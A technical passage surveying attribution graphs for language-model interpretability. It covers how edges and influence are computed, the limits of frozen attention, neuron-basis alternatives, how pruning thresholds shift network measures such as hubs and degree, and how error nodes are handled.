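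The general formula also has to cover cross-layer features and attention:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers from which the two features read. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's position reaches the target. It sums over every route through frozen attention heads and residual connections, but leaves out routes through other features, which have their own edges. Outgoing edges from token embeddings and error terms are computed the same way, with their own vectors replacing the activation and decoder vectors.

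One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features. These incoming edges add up to the target's pre-activation, its total input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

Any transcoder bias terms add a constant. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the direct effects are exact only if the attention patterns and normalisation denominators stay fixed.

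An attribution edge measures a direct effect on the target feature, whereas an EAP score estimates an effect on the final answer. An edge can be large even if its target doesn't affect the answer, so ranking nodes by their importance to the output requires a separate calculation.

### Influence

Suppose a graph has five nodes: a token embedding *e*, an error term *r*, two features *a* and *b*, and the output logit *y*. The influence calculation first divides the absolute value of each edge weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges entering the same target.

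| Target | Incoming edges | Total | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *e* 3, *r* 1 | 4 | *e* 0.75, *r* 0.25 |
| *b* | *a* 2, *r* 2 | 4 | *a* 0.5, *r* 0.5 |
| *y* | *a* 1, *b* 3 | 4 | *a* 0.25, *b* 0.75 |

Let $A$ now stand for the matrix of normalised weights, with one row per target and one column per source. $A$ contains the strengths of all one-step paths, $A^2$ those of all two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. Adding everything up gives the influence matrix:

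$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The sum ends by itself because the graph has no loops. In this example, the longest path has three steps. The row of $B$ for *y* contains each node's influence on the output:

| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *a* | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |
| *r* | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.0938 | 0.531 |
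| *e* | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2813 | 0.469 |

Feature *a*, for example, has a direct effect of 0.25 and an indirect effect through *b* of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the scores, weighted by each token's probability.

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards from *y* visits it. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with a probability equal to its normalised weight. Every walk ends at an embedding or an error term, so the scores of *e* and *r* add up to 1. The four scores add up to 2.375, the average number of steps in a walk.

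Influence discards two properties of the edges, the first of which is sign. If the edge from *a* to *y* were −1 instead of 1, the total input to *y* would fall from 4 to 2, but every influence score would stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In that case, the influence of *a* would be 0.5, all of it through *b*, and the calculation would omit the direct negative effect of *a* on *y*.

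Normalising also discards the size of a node's total input. A feature with inputs of +100 and −98 has a pre-activation of only 2, but the calculation treats it like any other feature with two inputs of nearly equal magnitude. A node can therefore have high influence even when other inputs cancel most of its contribution.

### Attention is only half there

Because attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph includes the information each head copies but not how the model computes which tokens the head attends to. Heads are also not nodes in the graph, because each edge sums over all the heads that carry information between two features. A head therefore couldn't be a hub in an attribution graph of GPT-2 Small, however much information passed through it, even though heads make up most of the nodes in that model's patching graph.

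This can remove the part of a computation that a researcher most wants to understand. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. Researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in much simpler models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

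The same problem occurred with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but doesn't show how the model picked that option over the other two. Interventions showed that "correct answer" features were crucial. The graph missed their role because they acted by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to.

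Later that year, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain attention patterns. Before the final step that turns scores into weights, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at the position that is looking (the query) and the position it looks at (the key):

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k .$$

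Writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features turns the attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum is a QK attribution. A second calculation, the head loading, measures how much of each edge passed through a particular attention head.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, earlier heads copied information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it, where a "name of aunt or uncle" feature became active. Heads at the second "Aunt" then attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the feature in the 3–10% of heads that contributed most, and only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads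 attended to "correct answer" features. The researchers could not fully trace how the model computed those features, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

In the extension, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The steps through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, which makes edges more specific to the prompt and possibly harder to interpret. Every path from the prompt's tokens to the output also has one step per layer, so path length carries no information. QK attributions don't fit into an ordinary graph because each one links a pair of features to an attention score.

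The method also doesn't automatically show why a head gave the other positions little weight. A head's attention is limited, so a high score at one position reduces the weight on the rest. Finding the important suppressive effects still takes manual inspection.

Frozen attention remains common, and Draye and colleagues list it as the first limitation of their 2026 library. Attention heads may be hard to label even when a graph includes them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues observe in *HeadVis* (2026) that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Anthropic's interpretability team, which introduced attribution graphs, may also do less work on these problems. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved away from fully decomposing models and towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

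### Features that stayed silent

Attribution graphs include only active features, but sometimes a feature's inactivity is what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default for questions about people, and features for well-known people suppress them. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features are missing from the graph.

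Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, but finding a relevant one among tens of millions is harder. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one prompt from each pair.

Out-degree is therefore biased against features that work by inhibition. A feature that turned off fifty others would have no edges to them. Negative edges appear only where the target stayed active despite the suppression.

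### How well do the edges predict interventions?

The most direct test of an edge is to change the source in the original model and see whether the target responds. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this test is nearly circular for direct edges. The edge weight comes from the same decoder and encoder vectors that determine the intervention's result, so with attention frozen, the target has to respond roughly as predicted. If a graph contains a path from A to B to C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so it is more informative to check whether C also changes.

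They tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and measuring the change in every later feature, relative to its original activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence of one feature on the other was 0.72, where 1 would mean that influence ranked every pair correctly. Influence is therefore a fairly good guide to which connections are stronger, but small differences in it are weak evidence. The test ignored signs. It also kept attention patterns fixed, so it couldn't detect errors caused by freezing them.

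In a separate comparison, a feature's influence on the logits predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did, which supports counting indirect paths. Both predicted the effect better than the feature's activation alone. Hanna and Ameisen give an example from Qwen3 14B. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model continues with "an", and the graph contains an "accountant" feature that feeds features for "a" and "an". Ablating such planning features made "an" less likely. When they changed the planning features but froze all the others, the effects were much weaker, so most of the effect seems to pass through intermediate features, as it does in the graph.

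Longer paths through the graph are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their activations shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The match got worse with every further layer. The direction of the shift drifted gradually, but its size could be very inaccurate, perhaps because the local replacement model can't adjust its normalisation. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

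Hub measures often depend on long paths. Betweenness counts these paths directly, and an early feature's influence is mostly a sum over them. The evidence for these measures is weaker than the evidence for a feature's immediate neighbours.

The published case studies look more successful than this decay would suggest, but their tests were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, checked only whether the effect had the expected direction, and chose the layers where it was largest. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations because setting them to zero had too little effect.

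### Graphs over neurons

Some researchers now question whether these graphs need transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built graphs directly from MLP neurons and found that they could be about as small as graphs of autoencoder features. Most of the field had dismissed neurons as units because a single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs.

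They trace effects with RelP, a form of relevance propagation, which is a family of methods that pass the output's score backwards through the network and are designed to preserve the total at every layer. RelP freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as an attribution graph does, and also treats each neuron's nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant. Neurons in recent models multiply two signals, which can cause double counting. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 6 for both, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradient, so each signal gets 3 and the total is 6.

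The weight of an edge between neurons $s$ and $t$ has a familiar form,

$$\text{RelP}_{s \to t} = v_s\, \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the neurons' activations and the derivative comes from the linearised model. Arora and colleagues then divide this by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own score on the output. If a quarter of a neuron's activation comes from *s* and the neuron adds 2 to the output, the edge has a flow of 0.5. Unlike influence, this number keeps its sign and has the same units as the output.

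About 200 neurons reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. The edges were less sparse, so a circuit with few neurons can still be a dense network. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, reaching just over 80% faithfulness required about 100,000 edges, or at least 100 incoming edges per neuron on average.

The method also reproduced a well-known result without transcoders. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons for the same question and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as the Claude features, and changing any group except "state" altered the model's answer.

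*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs whose nodes are input tokens, neurons and output logits, keeping a neuron if its score is above 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. The graphs have no error nodes because the neurons are part of the model itself. However, RelP also does not account for why attention patterns form.

RelP is itself an approximation, but it agrees well with integrated gradients, a slower method, in at least one case. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to choose candidate neurons in Pythia-1b before testing them causally. Of the top 50 neurons RelP identified, 44 were also in the top 50 from integrated gradients.

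Transcoders also appear to partly relearn neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron. In 13 open transcoders, such features made up around half of all activations in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one. In early layers, the share was at most a third.

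Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, then compared their features. With a million features per transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match, and these accounted for 13.7% of activations. About half of the matched features resembled single neurons. This is a concern for network analysis because, if most nodes depend on the random start of training, a hub in one graph may have no counterpart in a graph from another transcoder for the same model. These figures come from one layer of one model and one type of transcoder. The researchers note that another common type also has many features that recur across training runs but don't match neurons.

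In two open cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation. If so, the short paths in graphs built from such transcoders would be misleading.

However, transcoders reconstruct the output of MLP blocks more accurately and represent some narrow concepts that single neurons don't. For a set of common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

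The old objection to neurons, that one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, may also matter less for a graph of one prompt. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to questions about both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the name "John". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

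Neurons also have a practical advantage for measuring networks. They are fixed parts of the model, so two teams studying the same model start with the same possible nodes. If the teams used transcoders, they would first have to agree on which one.

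## How does the pruning threshold change the measured network?

Attribution graphs need pruning before people can read them. The exact threshold matters little for tracing paths by eye, as long as the main paths remain, but it matters much more for network analysis because it determines how many connections each node keeps.

### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune in two steps, using the influence scores described in the previous section:

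1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output. Keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the summed influence of all nodes, and delete the rest.
2. Normalise the edge weights again in the smaller graph and recalculate influence. Score each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it enters, or by the token's probability if it enters an output logit. Keep the top edges that together hold about 98% of the summed scores.

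The researchers who chose these thresholds call them arbitrary. They set the values by hand as a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a graph small enough to interpret.

A small change in the threshold can change which nodes remain, as the five-node graph from the previous section shows. Its influence scores were 0.75 for feature *b*, 0.625 for feature *a*, 0.531 for error term *r* and 0.469 for embedding *e*. Together, *b* and *a* hold 58% of the total, and adding *r* brings this to 80.3%. The published pseudocode stops adding nodes before the running total passes the threshold, so it deletes *r* at a threshold of 80% but keeps it at 81%.

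Suppose pruning keeps *r* and removes *e*. Before pruning, *r* supplied a quarter of the input to *a*. After the second normalisation, *r* supplies all of that input because *e*, the other source, is gone. The edge scores are now 0.75 for *b* to *y*, 0.625 for *r* to *a*, 0.375 for each of the two edges into *b*, and 0.25 for *a* to *y*. A 98% edge threshold keeps all five edges. An 85% threshold removes the edge from *a* to *y*, which halves the out-degree of *a*.

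The total influence counts a path once for every node on it, so long paths contribute more than short ones. As a result, keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the answer, and the same threshold will probably leave more nodes in a per-layer graph, where paths are longer, than in a cross-layer one.

With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though both figures vary with prompt length. The average number of edges per node therefore falls by a factor of about 50. Density, the share of possible connections that exist, falls by a factor of only about 5, because cutting the nodes tenfold also cuts the number of possible connections about a hundredfold.

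### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues also pruned the graph for another made-up-acronym prompt at four node thresholds. Completeness measures how much of the input to influential nodes the graph accounts for, and here deleted nodes count as unexplained. The last column gives the maximum possible number of forward edges among the remaining nodes.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Possible edges |
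|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 deletes about three quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. This is worthwhile for someone reading the graph, but the four graphs are very different inputs for a network measure. A node can have up to 235 neighbours in the largest graph but only 26 in the smallest. If the model had a module of 40 features, it would not fit in the smallest graph and would make up most of the nodes in the default graph.

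### Published graphs use different settings

With long prompts, researchers often have to prune before the graph is complete. They start at the output, compute the incoming edges of the most influential nodes found so far, and repeat until they reach a cap on the number of nodes. Hanna and Ameisen set this cap at 7,500 features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use 4,096 in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, where they study how language models store and retrieve facts about a user and report a hub in the late layers. Birardi and Paulo (2025) use 5,000 features in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, where they group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

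| Study | Feature cap | Node influence kept | Edge influence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | only for long prompts | 80% | 98% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 7,500 | 80% | 98% |
| Mao and colleagues | 4,096 | 80% | 95% |
| Birardi and Paulo | 5,000 | 80% | 85% |

Raising the pruning threshold from 95% to 98% can add many edges to the graph, because the last few percent of influence are usually spread across many weak edges. For example, if 100 strong edges hold 95% of the total influence and 3,000 equally weak edges hold the remaining 5%, a 95% threshold keeps 100 edges and a 98% threshold keeps 1,900.

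Hanna and Ameisen trace back from enough output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to 10 tokens, while Mao and colleagues aim for 80% and stop at 5. Birardi and Paulo prune a second time, keeping the features that account for 95% of the remaining influence, which usually leaves 200 to 700. Their graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" still has 1,182 features, compared with 21 in a hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring these graphs.

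Some researchers use different pruning rules. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes removing every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed value. This can keep a strong edge into a feature that doesn't affect the answer. *DifFRACT* (2026) first merges the positions where each feature occurs, then prunes by influence on a chosen feature instead of on the output. Before pruning, the merged graphs typically have about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges.

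*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) allows either one threshold for the whole graph or a separate cumulative cut for each layer. A single threshold can remove all the edges from a layer where they are weak, while a separate cut keeps the strongest edges in each layer. This choice could affect which layers appear to contain hubs. The method then keeps only the part of the graph that reaches the final prediction. *SCAN* (2026) similarly deletes nodes that have no outgoing edges after pruning. As with patching circuits, the resulting connectedness comes from the method.

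Pruning every graph in a study at the same threshold can still leave graphs of different sizes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) compares graphs from correct and incorrect reasoning steps. It prunes each graph to a share of influence, such as 80%, then computes density, degree and betweenness. If the influence in one graph is spread over twice as many features as in another, it will have about twice as many nodes after pruning. The two graphs could then differ in density because of their size, without any difference in how their features connect.

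### How a cut-off reorders hubs

Suppose node *u* has ten outgoing edges of weight 0.05, and node *v* has three of weight 0.3.

| Cut-off | Degree of *u* | Degree of *v* | Hub by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 3 | *u* |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | *v* |

*u* is clearly the hub at the lower cut-off but has no edges at the higher one, where a clean-up step would delete it. Cumulative thresholds have the same problem. The thirteen weights sum to 1.4, and the edges of *v* make up 64% of that total. A rule that kept the strongest edges up to 60% of the total weight would keep only edges of *v*, while a 98% rule would keep all thirteen.

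Both rankings are valid, since node *u* reaches more targets and node *v* has more total effect (0.9 compared with 0.5). The kind of broadcasting hub that workspace theory proposes might well look like *u*, with many modest connections, and a strict threshold would remove it first.

Influence pruning is also biased against nodes that combine many inputs, because the more inputs a node has, the smaller their normalised weights. For example, if two features each have an influence of 0.4, and one has 4 equal inputs while the other has 40, their incoming edges score 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. If the weakest edge that survives the threshold scores 0.05, the first feature keeps its in-degree of 4, while the second feature's in-degree falls from 40 to zero.

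### Faithfulness curves for patching circuits

For patching circuits, researchers often choose how many edges to keep by checking faithfulness. Elimadi defines it for a circuit with $k$ edges as

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})},$$

where $Y$ is the task metric. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the clean result, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted model. If the clean result is 4, the corrupted result is 0 and the circuit's is 3, then $F$ is 0.75.

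In September 2026, Elimadi used this curve to test whether adversarial training leads to smaller circuits. Two copies of GPT-2 Small received further training on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other partly on token embeddings that an attack had shifted slightly to make the model's predictions worse. Both copies still answered over 99% of the Mary-and-John prompts correctly. Elimadi then scored each model's edges with EAP-IG and measured $F$ at sixteen circuit sizes, seven of which appear below.

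| Edges kept | $F$, standard training | $F$, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness target. To reach 70% faithfulness, the standard model needs 512 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. The standard model needs more edges at 90% (4,000 compared with 1,000) and at 95% (16,000 compared with 2,000).

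The curve can also be summarised by the area under it, which is higher for the standard model (0.87 against 0.60). Elimadi treats the area as a measure of how well partial circuits recover the behaviour, and draws conclusions about circuit size only from targets of 85% and above. This separation makes sense because the area gives a lot of weight to tiny circuits. It uses a logarithmic scale for the number of edges, so going from 1 edge to 2 counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. Circuits with up to 64 edges score below zero in both models, meaning they do worse than the fully corrupted model. Elimadi suggests this is because ranking by absolute score lets in edges that work against the answer. The area also depends on how the edges are chosen. Switching to a greedy rule that keeps the circuit connected raised the EAP-IG area by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models.

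The eightfold gap at 95% is also less certain than it sounds. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 with 4,000. If the circuit has to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, it needs 8,000 edges, and the gap shrinks to twofold. The tested sizes also roughly double each time, so the true crossing points could be well below the reported ones.

The direction of the result is better supported. At 90% and 95%, the standard model needed more edges than each of the four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks. A second pair of models, trained on different text, gave the same result.

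The choice of target changes how the two models compare. If all 158 nodes remain, the average out-degree at the 95% target is about 101 in the standard model and 13 in the other. At the 85% target, the two models have the same average.

### Selecting for centrality

Influence pruning keeps nodes that have strong paths to the output. Influence is itself a kind of centrality, much like Katz centrality, which adds up paths across a network and gives less weight to longer ones. If an analyst finds that the nodes remaining after pruning are central, that result partly reflects the pruning rule, especially if the analyst used a related measure.

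Pruning would produce this effect even in a graph without any special structure. Suppose a graph has 1,000 features whose influence differs only by chance, and pruning keeps the 100 most influential. The edge step then favours connections into the most influential of those 100. The result is a compact group of influential features with strong links to one another, which is easy to mistake for a core.

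To test whether hubs in a pruned graph reflect structure or chance, the analyst can randomise the unpruned graph, prune the randomised versions with the same rule, and check whether the real graph still has stronger hubs after pruning. This requires access to the full graph. Comparing the nodes that were kept with those that were deleted can't separate structure from chance.

The same selection effect affects intervention experiments. Mao and colleagues compared their top ten circuit features with randomly chosen active features at the same layers and token position. This controls for depth but not influence. Since influence predicts the effect of ablating a feature, ablating the circuit features should have a larger effect whether or not they form a hub.

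Birardi and Paulo used a stricter control. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the capitals of 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for Texas. This worked for 40 states when they used features that their method had grouped by concept. Random features from the same layers never worked. Features picked purely by influence worked for at most 6 states, even when their combined influence was up to 2.9 times as high. A feature's influence is therefore a poor guide to whether it can steer the model to a particular answer. The experiment didn't test hubs, but researchers could use the same control to test claims about them, comparing each hub with equally influential features that have few connections.

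### Ways to reduce the dependence on a threshold

The most direct option is to skip pruning and use measures that account for edge weights. Ameisen and colleagues did this when they compared path lengths across types of transcoder. In the earlier example, the total outgoing weight is 0.9 for *v* and 0.5 for *u*, and computing it requires no threshold.

One problem with a full matrix is memory. With 7,500 features it has about 56 million entries, which are easy to store, but with 80,000 it has 6.4 billion and takes about 26 gigabytes. Capping the number of features solves this but brings back a form of pruning. Weak edges are a harder problem because the ranking could depend on the sum of many small estimates. If *u* had twenty edges of 0.05 instead of ten, its total would be 1.0 and it would overtake *v*. Measures that count neighbours, such as *k*-cores, also provide little information about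 a graph in which nearly every forward pair has some connection.

Analysts who need to count neighbours can report the result over a range of thresholds. For *u* and *v*, a sweep would show that the node with more neighbours changes once the cut-off rises above 0.05. A feature that stays among the top few hubs at every node threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 is a more convincing candidate than one that ranks there only at 0.8. A sweep takes little computation once the full graph exists, but it can end without a clear answer, and the analyst still has to choose the range. It also doesn't correct for selection, because every graph in the sweep comes from the same influence ranking.

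One way to compare graphs from different prompts or models is to match both the number of nodes and the number of edges, which gives them the same average degree. Matching density alone isn't enough, because larger graphs have a higher average degree at the same density. At a density of 10%, a graph with 55 nodes has an average of 2.7 outgoing edges per node, and one with 137 nodes has 6.8.

Two graphs of equal size can explain different amounts of behaviour. Elimadi's two circuits each have 512 edges but recover 73% and 61% of the behaviour. Forcing graphs to the same size can also add irrelevant edges to a concentrated circuit or remove real ones from a more spread-out circuit.

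The alternative is to match on faithfulness, so that each graph accounts for the same share of the behaviour. This makes the graphs comparable as explanations, but their sizes can differ by a factor of eight, as in Elimadi's example at 95%. Degrees and core sizes would need adjusting for graph size before they are compared. Matching also takes many runs of the model, and more than one size may fit the target because $F$ can fall as edges are added.

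The target depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Yu and colleagues prefer deletion to patching, and they measure task accuracy instead of the average logit difference, which a few extreme prompts can distort. They also remove the circuit and run what is left. For circuits from patching methods, the remainder still performed adequately, so those circuits had missed components that could do the task. Two circuits that match at 90% under patching may therefore not match under deletion.

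Matching attribution graphs on completeness takes less compute, since it needs no further runs of the model. But completeness is calculated from the same edge weights as the graph, so it can't show whether the original model works in the same way.

Sometimes a comparison can avoid most of the conflict between size and faithfulness. Elimadi's two circuits, at 1,000 edges each, recover 87% and 91% of the behaviour, so a difference in their hubs would be hard to attribute to size or faithfulness.

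## What do error nodes do to hubs and cores?

Error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, can have more outgoing edges than any feature, so a ranking by degree may put them at the top. If an analyst deletes them, the ranking of the remaining features can depend on the deletion method.

### Where error nodes come from

If an MLP block outputs (3, 1) at some token position and the transcoder outputs (2.5, 1.5), the error is the difference, (0.5, −0.5). A later feature whose encoder vector is (0.4, 0.2) receives 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from the error node.

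An error node has a stored value but no encoder vector, so nothing points into it. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere", although in the original model the missing output had causes in earlier layers. If feature A affects feature C through something the transcoder missed, the graph shows an error node feeding C but no link from A, so A looks less central than it is.

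Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much can get lost this way in graphs that connect sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. The public autoencoders leave between 6% and 22% of the variance unexplained. Li predicted how changing one feature would affect features two layers later. The relative error was 0.053 when the prediction followed the change through the whole residual stream, but 0.884 when it followed only what the middle layer's features captured and ignored any change in that layer's reconstruction error. Predicting no change would give a relative error of 1. The loss should be smaller with transcoders, because the residual stream carries information past them, but their graphs also treat reconstruction errors as fixed.

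The usual measure is normalised reconstruction error, the average squared error divided by the scale of the real output. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Squaring makes these errors look small; if the scale is the output's squared length, the typical error vector is about 34% as long as the output in the 18-layer model and 47% as long in Haiku.

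In 2026, Draye and colleagues reported that their cross-layer transcoders explain roughly 70–80% of the variance in GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 3.2 model, leaving 20–30% as error. Studies use different models, and some divide the error by the variance while others divide it by the squared length, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether transcoders have improved.

Error nodes are also numerous. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP blocks, so before pruning each token position has 17 error nodes alongside about 88 active features. Each error node combines everything the transcoder missed at that point, so it will overlap at least slightly with almost every later encoder vector. The proportion of error nodes can be far higher in other graphs. *DifFRACT* traces features in an image-generation model, and its graphs for image features average about 10,600 nodes before it merges positions. At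 most 1,000 of those are features, so at least nine in ten are error or input nodes.

Some of these nodes hold truncation error, which arises when tracing stops early. The untraced features have known outgoing edges but no computed incoming ones, so they look like error nodes. *DifFRACT* combines them into truncation-error nodes and keeps these separate from reconstruction errors. A lot of truncation error means that the tracing budget was too small, whereas a lot of reconstruction error means that the transcoder was inaccurate. More computing time helps only with truncation, and the gain can be modest. Tripling the budget from 500 to 1,500 backward passes doubled the size of the pruned graphs but raised the correlation with real ablation effects only from 0.66 to 0.69.

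### Replacement and completeness

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. Both can be described with the backward random walk used earlier to explain influence. The *replacement score* is the share of walks that end at a token embedding rather than an error node. The *completeness score* is the share of steps that land on something other than an error node. Equivalently, it is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features and embeddings, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

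In the five-node example, the error term *r* has an influence of 0.531 and the embedding *e* has 0.469, so the replacement score is 0.469. A walk takes 2.375 steps on average, and 0.531 of those land on *r*, which gives a completeness of 1 − 0.531/2.375 = 0.776. In general, if $R$ is the replacement score and $L$ is the average number of steps, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{L}.$$

A walk that passes through several features before ending in an error therefore counts partly toward completeness but not at all toward replacement. This difference matters on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

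| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Steps per walk implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | about 2.0 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | about 2.9 |

The two graphs have similar completeness because each step has about the same chance of hitting an error (20% and 22%). But walks in the per-layer graph take more steps to get back to the prompt, so many more of them hit an error on the way. The replacement score is therefore more relevant for measures that depend on whole paths.

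A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues describe tests of transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output. On GPT-2, the connection reduced reconstruction error without improving replacement scores, perhaps because it also passed on errors from earlier layers. In another test, fine-tuning the transcoders together brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

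The names of the scores are not fully standardised either. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions from Neuronpedia that give credit only to features assigned to a group. A graph with many ungrouped features can therefore score badly even if the transcoder is accurate.

### Four ways to treat them

An analyst can keep error nodes as ordinary nodes, delete them with or without rescaling the remaining inputs, or merge them into one node per layer. In the five-node graph, *r* supplies a quarter of the input to feature *a* and half the input to feature *b*. The table shows the results of keeping and removing *r*.

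| Measure | Kept | Deleted, not rescaled | Deleted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of *a* and *b* | 0.625, 0.75 | 0.625, 0.75 | 1.0, 0.75 |
| In-degree of *a* and *b* | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| PageRank of *b* divided by that of *a* | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Betweenness of *a* and *b* | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Nodes in the 2-core | *r*, *a*, *b*, *y* | *a*, *b*, *y* | *a*, *b*, *y* |
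| Average path length from *e* to *y* | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.75 |

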